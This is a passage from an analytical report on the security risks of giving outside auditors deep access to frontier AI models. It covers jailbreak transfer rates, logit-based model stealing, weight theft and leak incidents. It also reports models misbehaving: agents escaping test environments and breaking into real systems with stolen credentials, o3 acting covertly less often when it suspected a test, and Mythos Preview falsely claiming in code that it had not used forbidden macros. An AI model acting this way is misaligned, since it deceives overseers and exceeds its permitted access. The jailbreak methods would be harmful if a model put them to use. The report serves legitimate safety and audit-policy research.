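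Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, offer another explanation, which they illustrate with two very simple models. The first turns an input $x$ into a representation $\phi(x)$ and computes its output as

$$f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$$

The second gives exactly the same output for every input, but its representation is a rotated version of the first one's, and its $w$ is rotated to match. Any change to the input has the same effect on both models. Now suppose the attacker adds a change $\delta$ directly to the representation. The first model's output changes by $w \cdot \delta$ and the second's by $w \cdot Q\delta$, where $Q$ is the rotation. If the rotation is random and the representation has $H$ numbers, the strongest attack on the first model has an average effect on the second of only

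$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

times its original size. For $H = 4{,}096$ that is about 1.2%, and half the time the effect is in the wrong direction.

Gupta and colleagues think that giving a chatbot a picture is more like changing its representation than changing its input. In many of these models, a small adapter turns the picture into numbers and feeds them into a language model first trained on text. They tested the idea by optimising text suffixes on pairs of vision-language models and trying them on 14 others. Success rates ranged from 0% to 100%, so text attacks could transfer where pictures had failed. Images also transferred, but only between models whose representations were closely aligned.

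### What predicts transfer

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, measured similarity directly. They took 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with between half a billion and 70 billion weights, and ran 10,000 harmless prompts through each. For every prompt they recorded the 100 other prompts with the closest activations. If $G$ and $G'$ are the sets of neighbouring pairs in two models, the similarity of the models is

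$$\text{similarity} = \frac{|G \cap G'|}{|G \cup G'|}$$

A score of 1 means that the models agree on every neighbour, and 0 means that they agree on none. The score depends only on which prompts are close together, so rotating a model's representation doesn't change it. The result is therefore compatible with Gupta and colleagues' finding. Two models can group prompts the same way, which lets text attacks transfer, but use different coordinates, which stops attacks on the representation from transferring.

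Angell and colleagues then tried 33 published kinds of jailbreak on 313 harmful requests, collecting ten answers from each model to each jailbroken request. For each of the 380 ordered pairs of models, they checked how well a jailbreak's strength on one model predicted its success on the other. It predicted success well for every highly similar pair, but also for some dissimilar pairs, so a low similarity score doesn't guarantee safety. Similarity and transfer were more closely linked among models with at least 14 billion weights.

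This was only a correlation, so the team also used distillation to make some models more similar. They trained one open model, the student, on answers that another, the teacher, gave to 52,000 harmless instructions. They added examples of the student's own refusals so that it would keep its safeguards. In one pair, training Qwen-2.5-14B on answers from Gemma-2-27B raised their similarity from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs they tried, jailbreaks that were strong on the student were more successful on the teacher after distillation than before. Gradient attacks built on the distilled student also transferred better than those built on the original student.

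This experiment is close to the one Zou and colleagues had proposed, and it supports their explanation for GPT-3.5. It also suggests that keeping weights secret may protect companies less than they hope, because an attacker could use an ordinary account to collect harmless answers for training a student, without setting off filters that look for harmful requests. But all the teachers in this study were open models, and the largest had 27 billion weights. The method may work less well on a far larger closed model, since there is a limit to how closely a small student can copy it. Angell and colleagues found that distilling a larger Llama model into a smaller one hardly changed how similar the two models were.

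Whether an attack transfers depends on the attack as well as the models. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) made 10,000 GCG suffixes for each of four small open models. In most of their tests, the best predictor of whether a suffix would work on a new request was how far it pushed the activations away from the refusal direction. Similarity in meaning between the old and new requests predicted little.

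They also found that suffixes built on Llama 3.2, the harder of the two models to jailbreak, worked on Qwen 2.5 much more often than Qwen's suffixes worked on Llama. One pair of small models is weak evidence for a general rule, but if the pattern holds more widely, an attacker will do badly with a surrogate that is much easier to break than the target.

### Tests on newer closed models

Gradient suffixes have done badly on newer commercial models. *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026) took jailbreaks that had worked on the open model Qwen3-8B and tried them on OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

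| Attack built on Qwen3-8B | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| GCG (gradient suffix) | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| PAIR (rewriting) | 18.7% | 27.3% |
| Best earlier attack on reasoning models | 50.0% | 52.0% |
| New reinforcement-learning attack | 64.0% | 71.3% |

Every attack used the same surrogate and targets, so the very large differences in results come from the attacks themselves. Transfer therefore depends too much on the attack for a general answer about jailbreaks to be useful. With the right attack, someone using a free eight-billion-weight model could get most requests past o4-mini's safeguards, but they could not do so with GCG.

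Newer gradient attacks still transfer much better to some models than to others. *TAO-Attack* optimised a suffix on Vicuna-7B that succeeded 82% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Its success rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models were higher than those of earlier gradient attacks but still low. This is what one would expect if Vicuna's training on ChatGPT's answers explains much of the 2023 result.

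*JailBound* (November 2026) built attacks on Qwen2.5-14B and tried them on a wide range of models. The attacks transferred least often to models from Anthropic and OpenAI, more often to Gemini, and most often to several families of open models. Averaged over the two versions of the attack, the transfer rate was 56.5% to Qwen2.5-32B and 24.0% to Llama-3.2-11B. The version optimised more aggressively for Qwen2.5-14B transferred less well, which fits the overfitting that Zou and colleagues saw three years earlier.

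Images again did worst. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026), researchers optimised an image on Qwen2-VL-7B and showed it to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The success rate rose from 24% without an attack to 26% with the image on GPT-5, but fell from 30% to 20% on Claude. The researchers blame the size difference between the surrogate and the targets, and say they lacked the computing power to try a larger surrogate. An attacker with more computing power might do better.

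GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in 2025, and today's leading models are much more capable. The open models available as surrogates have improved too, so it isn't obvious whether attacks now transfer to the leading models more or less easily.

### What transfer means for an auditor's access

If attacks transfer well between models, attackers who have open-weight models already have much of what an auditor's access would give them. Suppose an attack using the target's own gradients gets 80% of harmful requests through, and an attack built on an open-weight model gets 70% through. A leak from the auditor would raise attackers' success rate by at most ten percentage points. Refusing the auditor access would give the company little protection, and the company would miss whatever the auditor might have found.

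If attacks transfer poorly, white-box access can add a lot of risk. When a surrogate attack succeeds only 5% of the time, access to the target's own gradients could raise the success rate by up to 75 percentage points, so the company has good reason to guard them closely. It has good reason to guard the weights too, since a thief who has them no longer needs a surrogate.

People sometimes make inconsistent claims about how easily attacks transfer between models. They cannot consistently argue both that white-box audits are safe because attacks transfer so easily and that closed models are safe from attacks built on open ones. Anyone who fears auditors' access because the target's gradients are uniquely valuable must also accept that open-weight models are less of a threat to closed ones.

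White-box access may add little risk even when attacks transfer poorly between models, because attackers can also use black-box attacks. If a black-box attack succeeds 78% of the time and a white-box attack succeeds 80% of the time, access to the target's gradients adds only two percentage points. The gap is often about this small for attacks on trained refusals.

The case for protecting gradients is strongest for models that accept images. Attacks on these models succeed almost every time when they use the target's own gradients, but attack images built on other models barely work. The case may also be strong for safety filters. The transfer experiments mostly tested refusals that developers trained into the model, so they provide little evidence about whether an attack built on an open filter would also get past a company's private one.

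Strong transfer makes an auditor's access less valuable to an attacker, but it also makes leaks a risk to other companies. If an auditor finds a jailbreak in one company's model and it leaks, it may also work on competitors' models, and those companies may not know that they have anything to fix. Ball and colleagues' lopsided result suggests that this risk could be greatest when the audited model is the best defended.

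### When a closed model has an open relative

Many companies build products by fine-tuning an open-weight model and keeping the result private. An attacker who knows which open-weight model a company used can use it as an unusually good surrogate for the private one.

Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, measured how good. They took eight open chat models and fine-tuned each on five ordinary tasks, such as mathematics, coding and following instructions. They then ran GCG on the fine-tuned model itself, on the public model it came from, and on a set of surrogates chosen without knowing the base. Averaged over all eight base models, the success rates on the fine-tuned models were:

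| Where the attacker built the attack | Average success |
|---|---|
| On the fine-tuned target itself | 49.8% |
| On its public base model | 21.9% |
| On other surrogates, without knowing the base | 13.1% |

Knowing the base model helped the attacker on six of the eight models. By this measure, access to the target's own gradients added about 28 percentage points when the base model was public and 37 when the attacker didn't know it.

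Tan and colleagues then designed an attack for this situation. It uses other fine-tuned versions of the same base model, which an attacker could make at home, to learn which jailbreaks are likely to survive fine-tuning. It succeeded 75.9% of the time on average without any access to the target, more often than ordinary GCG did with full access. A better attack with full access would presumably succeed even more often.

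For a company whose product is a lightly fine-tuned open model, then, white-box auditing adds little risk of new jailbreaks, because attackers can do most of the development on the public base model. But the targets in this experiment were the researchers' own models, which had no filters and no extra safety training after fine-tuning.

Some developers publish open models alongside their closed ones, and the open models may be better surrogates for the closed ones than unrelated models are. *New Wide-Net-Casting Jailbreak Attacks Risk Large Models* (2026) paired Alibaba's closed Qwen-VL-Max with the open Qwen2-VL-7B, and Zhipu's closed GLM-4V-Plus with the open GLM-4V-9B. Attacks built on chosen pairings like these transferred better than attacks built on random ones. The chosen pairings also included one between unrelated developers, so the improvement doesn't measure the effect of a shared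 developer alone.

### From the audited checkpoint to the released model

Auditors often work on a checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training. Attacks built on the checkpoint may stop working if the company trains the model further before release.

Attacks that use images quickly lose most of their effect when the model is trained further. Schaeffer and colleagues optimised an image against a model that had been through its training data once, then tried it on later checkpoints of the same model. The original checkpoint's answers scored about 87.5% for harmfulness and usefulness. After two more passes through the data, the score was about 40%, compared with about 30% without any attack, so roughly a sixth of the attack's effect remained. But tripling the amount of this training is a large change, and the image kept more of its effect on checkpoints closer to the original. A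 company that makes only small adjustments to its model between the audit and the release can't rely on those adjustments to block the attack.

Text attacks can also keep working after a model is trained further. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, GCG attacks built on a base model succeeded on its fine-tuned versions a little under half as often as attacks built directly on those versions. *REPRO* (2026) reports that attacks found on xAI's Grok-2 often worked on Grok-3 and Grok-4.1 with minimal changes, but it didn't measure how often.

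A series of checkpoints can also be more useful to an attacker than the finished model. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) describes a gradient attack that uses checkpoints saved during a model's training to resist prompt injection. The researchers used this method to build a suffix on one defended Llama model and tried it on Meta-SecAlign-8B, a related model with a similar defence. It succeeded 63.9% of the time, while an ordinary GCG suffix never succeeded. When the researchers also had the second model's weights, five more optimisation steps raised the success rate to 78.3%. Ordinary GCG still had a success rate of zero after 5,000 steps. Suffixes built on checkpoints of Mistral and Qwen models didn't transfer to the Llama model at all.

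Under the access scheme that Charnock and colleagues proposed, auditors can query earlier checkpoints even at the lowest level of access, and at the highest level they also get gradients. Having both for a whole series of checkpoints may be considerably more useful to an attacker than having gradients for the final model alone, so a company could reasonably allow gradient access to one checkpoint and only queries to the rest. It can also take every input that succeeded in the audit and run it on the release version before launch, which takes little effort, to see which attacks still work.

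## Could the model or its defences leak through an auditor?

If a jailbreak leaks from an audit, the company can train the model to refuse it or train a filter to block it, but if the weights leak, the company can't repair the stolen copy. The thief has permanent white-box access and can remove the model's refusals, and the company's filters and account checks no longer apply. Running a leading model takes a lot of expensive hardware, which rules out most criminals but not a government or a rival company.

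The thief can also use the copy to attack the public version the company still runs. Tan and colleagues' results on fine-tuned models suggest that retraining that version a little would weaken these attacks but not stop them.

### Rebuilding part of a model from its answers

An attacker can sometimes steal part of a model without obtaining the model file. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the whole last layer of two commercial language models through OpenAI's public interface.

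The last layer turns the model's final activations into logits:

$$z = Wx$$

Here $x$ is a list of $h$ activations, where $h$ is the model's width, $z$ is the list of logits, one per token in the vocabulary, and $W$ is the layer's table of weights. In the 7-billion-weight version of Meta's LLaMA, the width is 4,096 and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. The model calculates 32,000 logits from only 4,096 numbers, so the logits can't vary freely.

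This is why full logits reveal a model's width. If someone collects the logits for many different prompts from a model with a width of 4,096, each of the first 4,096 lists adds something new, and every later list is a combination of the earlier ones. Carlini and colleagues found the width of Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, from slightly more than 2,048 lists. They tested six open models, and their estimates for five were within one of the true width. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they got 757 instead of 768, and found that the model uses only 757 dimensions.

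The attacker can also recover the layer $W$ from the same lists, but only multiplied by an unknown square matrix, which amounts to a change of coordinates.

No commercial service that the team knew of returned full logits. But OpenAI's service showed the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let users raise or lower the logits of chosen tokens. The team could use these two features to reconstruct the full logits, and they attacked several of OpenAI's models with its permission.

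| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that the widths were correct and asked the team not to publish those of the GPT-3.5 models. To keep the weights secure, the team didn't extract the full layer of either GPT-3.5 model.

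The last layer holds a small share of a model's weights, about 2% (131 million) in the 7-billion-weight LLaMA and 0.4% in the 65-billion-weight version. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract the layers beyond it, because the rest of the model isn't linear. They also saw no immediate practical consequences of someone learning the last layer, but left open whether knowing it could strengthen other attacks.

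OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. The attack was ten times cheaper for someone who could both adjust logits and see log-probabilities, so the team suggested, among other defences, forbidding the use of both in the same query. Adding noise to the logits would also work, but would make them less useful to honest users, including auditors.

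An auditor who receives full logits doesn't have to reconstruct them, so finding a width of 2,048 would take about 2,000 queries. The attack on babbage took up to four million, but those cost the researchers only $2, so the saving hardly matters. The width is also mainly a trade secret, useful to a competitor who wants to know how large the model is. The risk of extraction is therefore a weak reason to refuse auditors logits.

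### What activations and gradients could give away

Anyone who can compute a model's gradients can build a nearly exact copy of it if the model is small and simple enough. Milli and colleagues showed this in 2019 for networks with two layers and a very simple rule for switching units on and off, as Carlini and colleagues recount. Later researchers estimated gradients from ordinary outputs and copied somewhat deeper networks.

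None of these methods scale to commercial language models, according to Carlini and colleagues, who list several obstacles. Some matter less for an auditor, such as the difficulty of estimating gradients from text, since white-box access provides them directly. Other obstacles apply to everyone. Language models contain components that the known methods can't handle, and they are orders of magnitude larger than any network researchers have copied this way.

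Activations are potentially more revealing, because a layer's inputs $x$ and outputs $y$ can together give away its weights $W$. If $x$ and $y$ each have $d$ numbers, solving for $W$ takes at least $d$ pairs:

$$d \text{ pairs} \times 2d \text{ numbers per pair} = 2d^2 \text{ numbers}$$

The table $W$ has only $d^2$ weights, so the thief has to collect at least two numbers for every weight they recover. For a width $d$ of 8,192, that is about 134 million numbers for 67 million weights.

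A thief who did the calculation inside the company's computing environment would still have to get the weights out. Large commercial models typically use 4 or 8 bits for each weight, so a model with a trillion weights takes up 500 to 1,000 gigabytes. That much data fits on a portable drive but would be easy to notice if sent over a monitored connection. A cap on outgoing data therefore guards against a thief who rebuilds the weights as well as one who copies the file.

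It is less clear how much of a leading model an auditor could rebuild in practice. Carlini and colleagues tested only what public services returned, so their results don't show what someone could do with activations from every layer. They also cite a 2020 study by Wei and colleagues, which found that an attacker whose software runs on the same server as a model can work out the sizes of all its hidden layers. A company that lets auditors run their own code on the model's server should consider this risk, even if its interface returns nothing sensitive.

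A competitor may not need an exact copy of the model. Through distillation, it can train its own model on the target's answers, which any customer can collect. An auditor who reads the model's raw reasoning, which companies often hide from customers, would have better training material. But useful distillation takes a large set of answers, and a company can check whether an auditor's queries look like an evaluation or an attempt to collect training data.

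### Defences are easier to carry out than models

A cap on outgoing data won't stop an auditor from writing down or remembering a 20-token string that gets past a model's refusals. The same goes for the score above which a filter blocks a request, or the fact that the filter performs badly in a certain language. These leaks are less serious than stolen weights because the company can respond to them, but only if it knows about them.

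A safety filter is larger than a single jailbreak but much smaller than the model it protects. The open filter that *Claudini* attacked has 20 billion weights, so at 4 bits each it would take up about 10 gigabytes. A stolen filter may also be more useful than its size suggests to someone attacking the public service, because gradients seem to help most against strong filters and add little against trained refusals.

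An attacker might not need the filter's weights. Carlini and colleagues distinguish between attackers who want a copy that behaves identically on every input and those who only want one that performs equally well on a particular task. A rough imitation of a filter, trained on leaked requests and the scores the filter gave them, might be good enough to develop attacks on, though it is uncertain whether those attacks would work on the real filter. Still, a company that gives an auditor a filter's scores should treat the resulting logs as sensitive.

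### How one taskforce rates the risks

The most detailed attempt to rate these risks is *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. It draws on three online workshops held between October and December 2025 and on discussions with individual experts. The 39 experts who took part came from AI companies, evaluators, government, cybersecurity and academia. Google supported the project, and companies and evaluators both have a stake in its findings. The study covers closed models and private evaluators but not government testing bodies.

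The taskforce sorted the risks into seven categories:

- **Model theft** means getting a working copy, by taking the weights or by distillation.
- **Capability reconstruction** means learning enough about how a company built a model to build a similar one.
- **Model manipulation** means changing the model itself, for example by adding a hidden backdoor.
- **Jailbreak** covers any way of getting past the safeguards without changing the model.
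- **Accidental exposure** needs no attacker, only a mistake.
- **Credential compromise** means that someone steals an evaluator's login.
- **Access persistence** means that access stays open after the evaluation ends.

The matrix rates how much each type of access contributes to each risk, including weaponisation, the real-world harm that can follow. The table gives the ratings for sending queries, reading the model's internals and changing them.

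| Risk | Sending queries | Reading internals | Changing internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Medium | High | Medium |
| Capability reconstruction | Low | Medium | Not applicable |
| Model manipulation | Not applicable | Not applicable | High |
| Jailbreak | High | Medium | High |
| Weaponisation | Medium | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium |
| Credential compromise | Medium | Medium | Medium |
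| Access persistence | Medium | Not applicable | High |

For jailbreaks, the table rates query access higher than access to the weights because people jailbreak models by sending them queries. "High" means that the access is a main way of carrying out the attack, which would be much harder without it, and "medium" means that the access helps but isn't the main route. The higher rating therefore doesn't mean that an auditor who can only send queries is more dangerous than one who can read the weights.

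The ratings therefore don't measure added risk. Every customer can send queries, so an auditor who does the same adds little risk, even if the rating is high. The matrix also contains no probabilities, and Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative. The matrix is most useful as a checklist of what could go wrong with a particular kind of access.

Hurel and colleagues conclude that the ability to change a model's internals carries the most risk. They cite a 2023 experiment in which Lermen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat, an open model with 70 billion weights, to undo its safety training. Hurel and colleagues worry that a manipulative change would persist and affect everyone who later used the model, but this can happen only if the altered weights reach the public service. An auditor can't plant a backdoor in the product by fine-tuning a separate copy that the company then deletes.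 The high rating for theft through reading internals likewise assumes that the auditor can access the weights themselves, not just the results of calculations that use them.

The results of earlier evaluations are rated "high" for accidental exposure and "medium" for jailbreaks, because they show which weaknesses the company already knows about. This supports treating an auditor's notes as a security risk, whatever access the auditor had. It is also one reason companies want to redact audit reports.

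Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that "some of the threats are hypothetical". Most of the real incidents they cite did not involve audits, and companies disclose few incidents of any kind.

### Leaks and breaches so far

LLaMA is the clearest example of weights leaking after a company shared them with outsiders. In February 2023, according to Hurel and colleagues, Meta distributed the model to approved outside researchers without restricting access to the underlying files. Someone then put the full model, including its weights, on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues classify this as accidental exposure, which is a fair description of Meta's part in it, but whoever uploaded the file did so deliberately. The recipients weren't auditors under contract, but they had a copy of the weights on their own machines, which is the access a company should be most reluctant to give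 an auditor.

The incident closest to misuse of an evaluator's access happened in April 2026. According to *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), a group of users reached Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had billed as too dangerous to release, reportedly by guessing its online location. The group used the model but did not take its weights. techyes' *Anthropic claude mythos breach humiliation* cites a Bloomberg report that one member had access through contract work evaluating Anthropic's models. The group had also used information from a breach at Mercor, a company that makes AI training data. One security expert told SiliconANGLE (2026) that the breach took only "a contractor, a URL pattern and a Day-One guess".

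The Mythos incident supports the worry about outside evaluators, but not about white-box access in particular. The group needed only query access to a model it wasn't supposed to reach. Also, a contractor who evaluates models for a company isn't necessarily an independent auditor.

Evaluators can also cause harm without leaking anything. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems because of a misconfiguration in an outside evaluator's test environment. CRN's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* names the evaluator as Irregular and counts six test runs. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with the evaluator had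 left the environment online. The models treated real systems as part of the exercise.

Companies make such mistakes in their own tests too. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that in July a large group of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and used stolen login details to break into Hugging Face, a hub for sharing AI models. OpenAI then brought in METR to investigate.

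Attackers have also breached companies through their suppliers. In August 2025, Google's security researchers reported that attackers had stolen access tokens for Drift, a Salesloft chatbot. Businesses had connected Drift to their customer records, so the attackers could use the tokens to take large amounts of data. Hurel and colleagues use this case to illustrate credential compromise. An auditor's account is the same kind of trusted outside connection, though no auditor was involved in this case.

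In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral said that its AI agents had found paths into Anthropic's sales, human resources and IT systems in under 12 hours (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). The agents got in through third-party software (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*). Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached some data, but said that the weights, source code and customers' conversations with Claude were untouched. It also said that it had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it and had closed off the access the same day (AiSeek, 2026, *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours*).

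This breach didn't involve an auditor either, but the data that Cathedral reached included meeting notes and Slack messages, which suggests that records like these are the most exposed part of an audit. If a company's staff discuss an auditor's findings in them, an intruder could read about the model's weaknesses without access to the weights.

### The OpenAI dismissals

In the most disputed case, OpenAI fired three members of its safety team for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The Wall Street Journal reported the firings on October 1, 2026, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026). OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information and broken its trust.

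The three, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, dispute this. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak was the technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak says OpenAI gave the reason for the dismissal only verbally, as "the way I communicated with METR", and that talking to METR was part of the job. In their joint letter, the researchers say Balesni removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Wang says OpenAI's stated reason concerned access to an executive's email and had nothing to do with METR. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but didn't link the dismissals to METR and hasn't published the specifics.

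Even if the original accusation is true, it would mean that employees told an auditor more than the company wanted, not that the auditor passed anything on. The dispute shows that a company and its staff can disagree about what an auditor may know. The researchers fear that OpenAI will use the dismissals to justify giving auditors less access.

### Are auditors riskier than employees?

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors need not pose more risk than employees do. Some employees have been accused of leaks or theft. The Decoder reports that OpenAI fired two AI safety researchers in 2024 for alleged leaks. Hurel and colleagues report that US prosecutors charged a former Google employee in 2025 with economic espionage and theft of trade secrets about the company's AI supercomputing centres.

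These cases don't show that the average employee is riskier than the average auditor, because AI companies have far more employees than auditors. Nor can auditors take much comfort from their own record, because so few of them have had deep access. Suppose auditors had carried out 30 deep audits without a leak. If the true chance of a leak were 10% per audit, a clean record of this length would still happen about 4% of the time:

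$$0.9^{30} \approx 0.04$$

So 30 clean audits would be good evidence that the risk was below 10% per audit, but not that it was below 1%.

Casper and colleagues' claim also concerns individual people, and an audit adds more than people. Each outside organisation has its own laptops, email accounts, cloud storage and IT staff, and an intruder can get in through any of them. When the probabilities are small, the expected number of leaks in a year is roughly

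$$n_e p_e + n_a p_a + kq$$

where $n_e$ and $n_a$ are the numbers of employees and auditors with access, $p_e$ and $p_a$ are the chances that each of them causes a leak, $k$ is the number of outside organisations and $q$ is the chance of a leak through one organisation's systems.

If 1,000 employees at a company have a certain kind of access, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a leak in a given year, the expected number of leaks that year is 0.1. Ten equally trustworthy auditors would add only 0.001. If they all work for one organisation whose systems have a one in 100 chance of causing a leak, that would add another 0.01, ten times as much as the auditors. The total would rise by 11%, to 0.111.

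The same auditors make a much bigger difference when few employees have the access they are given. If only 20 employees can copy the weights, the expected number of leaks is 0.002. Letting the ten auditors keep a copy on their organisation's systems would raise it to 0.013, more than six times as high. Having them work on the company's own machines, under the same rules as its staff, would raise it to only about 0.003. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that Casper and colleagues' argument holds up best when auditors work inside the company's systems and companies compare them with the employees who have the same permissions, not with the whole workforce.

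Companies also have to revoke the access they grant. Wang says that OpenAI had granted access to the executive's email for recruiting, and that its IT staff never completed a request to remove it. If that is right, a company can fail to revoke an employee's access even when the employee asks it to. An auditor's account may be easier to forget, because the auditor leaves when the evaluation ends and may have no manager inside the company to notice that the account is still open.

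An auditor may know several companies' secrets, while an employee usually knows only one company's. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so an intruder in its systems might find material about both. Auditors have a strong reason to be careful because their business depends on companies trusting them, but careful organisations also get hacked. The danger is smaller if each client's material stays on that client's machines than if the auditor gathers findings from all its clients in one place.

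## What do auditors find with internal access that they would otherwise miss?

Internal access is worth the risks only if it shows auditors something they would miss by only querying the model. Sometimes it does. Auditors have used fine-tuning to expose an ability that prompting failed to bring out, and researchers have found signs in a model's activations that it recognised a test without mentioning it. But in the largest comparison of auditing tools so far, the best ones didn't use the model's internals.

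### Why clean answers prove little

Casper and colleagues base their case for internal access on the fact that an auditor can only ever try a finite number of inputs. Suppose a model fails on a share $p$ of prompts, and an auditor sends it $n$ prompts at random. The chance of seeing no failures is

$$(1-p)^n$$

which drops below 5% once $p$ is larger than about $3/n$. After 100,000 clean answers, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the model fails on fewer than 3 prompts in 100,000. If the public service then answers a billion prompts a day, that still leaves room for 30,000 failures a day.

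Even this modest claim assumes that the test prompts resemble those the model will receive in use, including prompts from people trying to make it fail, and that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. A backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour, violates the first assumption. If the trigger is a string of five tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are $10^{25}$ possible strings, and random prompts will practically never contain the right one.

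Casper and colleagues want auditors to search for a model's worst case rather than find it by chance. Gradient searches often produce attack strings that look like gibberish, which people and language models writing in plain English would be very unlikely to try. Auditors can also optimise a change to the model's activations until it misbehaves. Changing activations gives them more freedom than any prompt would, so a model that withstands these changes will probably withstand prompts too. Casper and colleagues' evidence for that inference comes from vision models. The argument is weaker for chatbots, because gradient attacks on text have done worse than black-box attacks in most direct comparisons.

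The case for internal access is stronger when auditors are looking for knowledge that training has suppressed. In Che and colleagues' tampering experiment, fine-tuning recovered knowledge that no input attack could recover.

Internal access also lets auditors test a model's explanations of its decisions. When someone asks a language model why it made a decision, its answer often doesn't match the computation that produced the decision. This matters legally in places such as the European Union, where people harmed by an automated decision may have a right to an explanation. A system can pass a simple statistical test for discrimination while its internal reasoning is biased, and a developer who knows the test can adjust the outputs on the test cases without fixing the bias.

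With black-box access, auditors can only test the parts of a system together. If the public service refuses a request, an auditor may not be able to tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked it, and so can't say how safe the system would be if one of them failed.

In principle, someone who fully understood a model's computations could show that a particular failure can't happen. Researchers have come close to this only for networks doing simple tasks, and Casper and colleagues call scaling this up an open challenge. For now, internal access gives auditors more ways to find faults, but it doesn't guarantee that a model with no known faults is safe.

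### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness undermines the second assumption, that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) report that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

The clearest evidence that awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour comes from a 2025 study of OpenAI's o3 by Bronson Schoen and colleagues, a joint project between OpenAI and Apollo Research. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026), a collaboration with the auditing institute AVERI, gives the figures. When the researchers removed the parts of o3's reasoning that speculated about being tested, its rate of covert actions (hidden misbehaviour) rose from 13.2%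 to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. The starting rates differ, presumably because the researchers could remove these passages only from runs that contained them.

o3 misbehaved only about half as much when it suspected a test as when it didn't. To discover this, researchers had to read the model's raw reasoning and edit it before the model continued. Ordinary customers can't do that, but it doesn't require access to activations, gradients or weights.

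The effect may not be general. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which similar edits had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models.

Editing the reasoning also works only if the model writes its suspicions down. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports a search for suspicions that the model kept out of its text. Anthropic first removed simulated conversations whose set-up mentioned testing or monitoring. Just before each of the model's replies in the rest, it applied an activation verbaliser, a tool that turns activations into a short description in words. It found no sign of evaluation awareness in 83.0% of the replies, unclear signs in 9.4%, and awareness in 7.6%.

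Apollo Research breaks the last figure down into 6.5% of replies where the awareness appeared only in the activations and 0.8% where it appeared only in the text, which leaves 0.3% where it appeared in both. An auditor who read only the text would therefore have missed most of the replies that showed awareness.

Judging by the same numbers, the verbaliser also seems to miss a lot. The model mentioned being tested in 1.1% of its replies, and the verbaliser clearly picked up awareness in only about a quarter of those. One reason may be that it read the activations before the reply began, too early to catch a suspicion that arose later. False alarms seem rarer. The tool flagged only seven of about 2,700 replies from real coding work inside Anthropic, though Anthropic warns that real conversations with higher stakes might trigger it more often.

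Anthropic also tested whether this awareness made the model behave better. In an early version of Mythos Preview, researchers suppressed the activation patterns linked to being tested and compared the results with those from suppressing random patterns. Misbehaviour rose moderately, mostly because the model cooperated more with people who wanted to misuse it. Deception hardly changed, and the altered model still misbehaved less than two unaltered earlier Claude models. So evaluation awareness had made the audit of Mythos Preview somewhat too favourable, but it doesn't seem to have hidden anything dramatic. Outside auditors would need to read and change activations to check this independently, and Apollo Research wants companies to offer them a version of the model that allows this.

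Activations can also give evidence of a model's purpose. During training, Mythos Preview used macros in a task that prohibited them and added a line of code stating that it had not. Anyone who read the code could have spotted the false statement. The model's written reasoning didn't mention fooling a grader, but the verbaliser's output described the line as a trick to mislead one. Anthropic didn't test whether this hidden reasoning had caused the behaviour.

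According to the system card for Mythos 5, a newer model, Anthropic still finds significant rates of evaluation awareness, which the model still doesn't always put into words.

### How far to trust these readings

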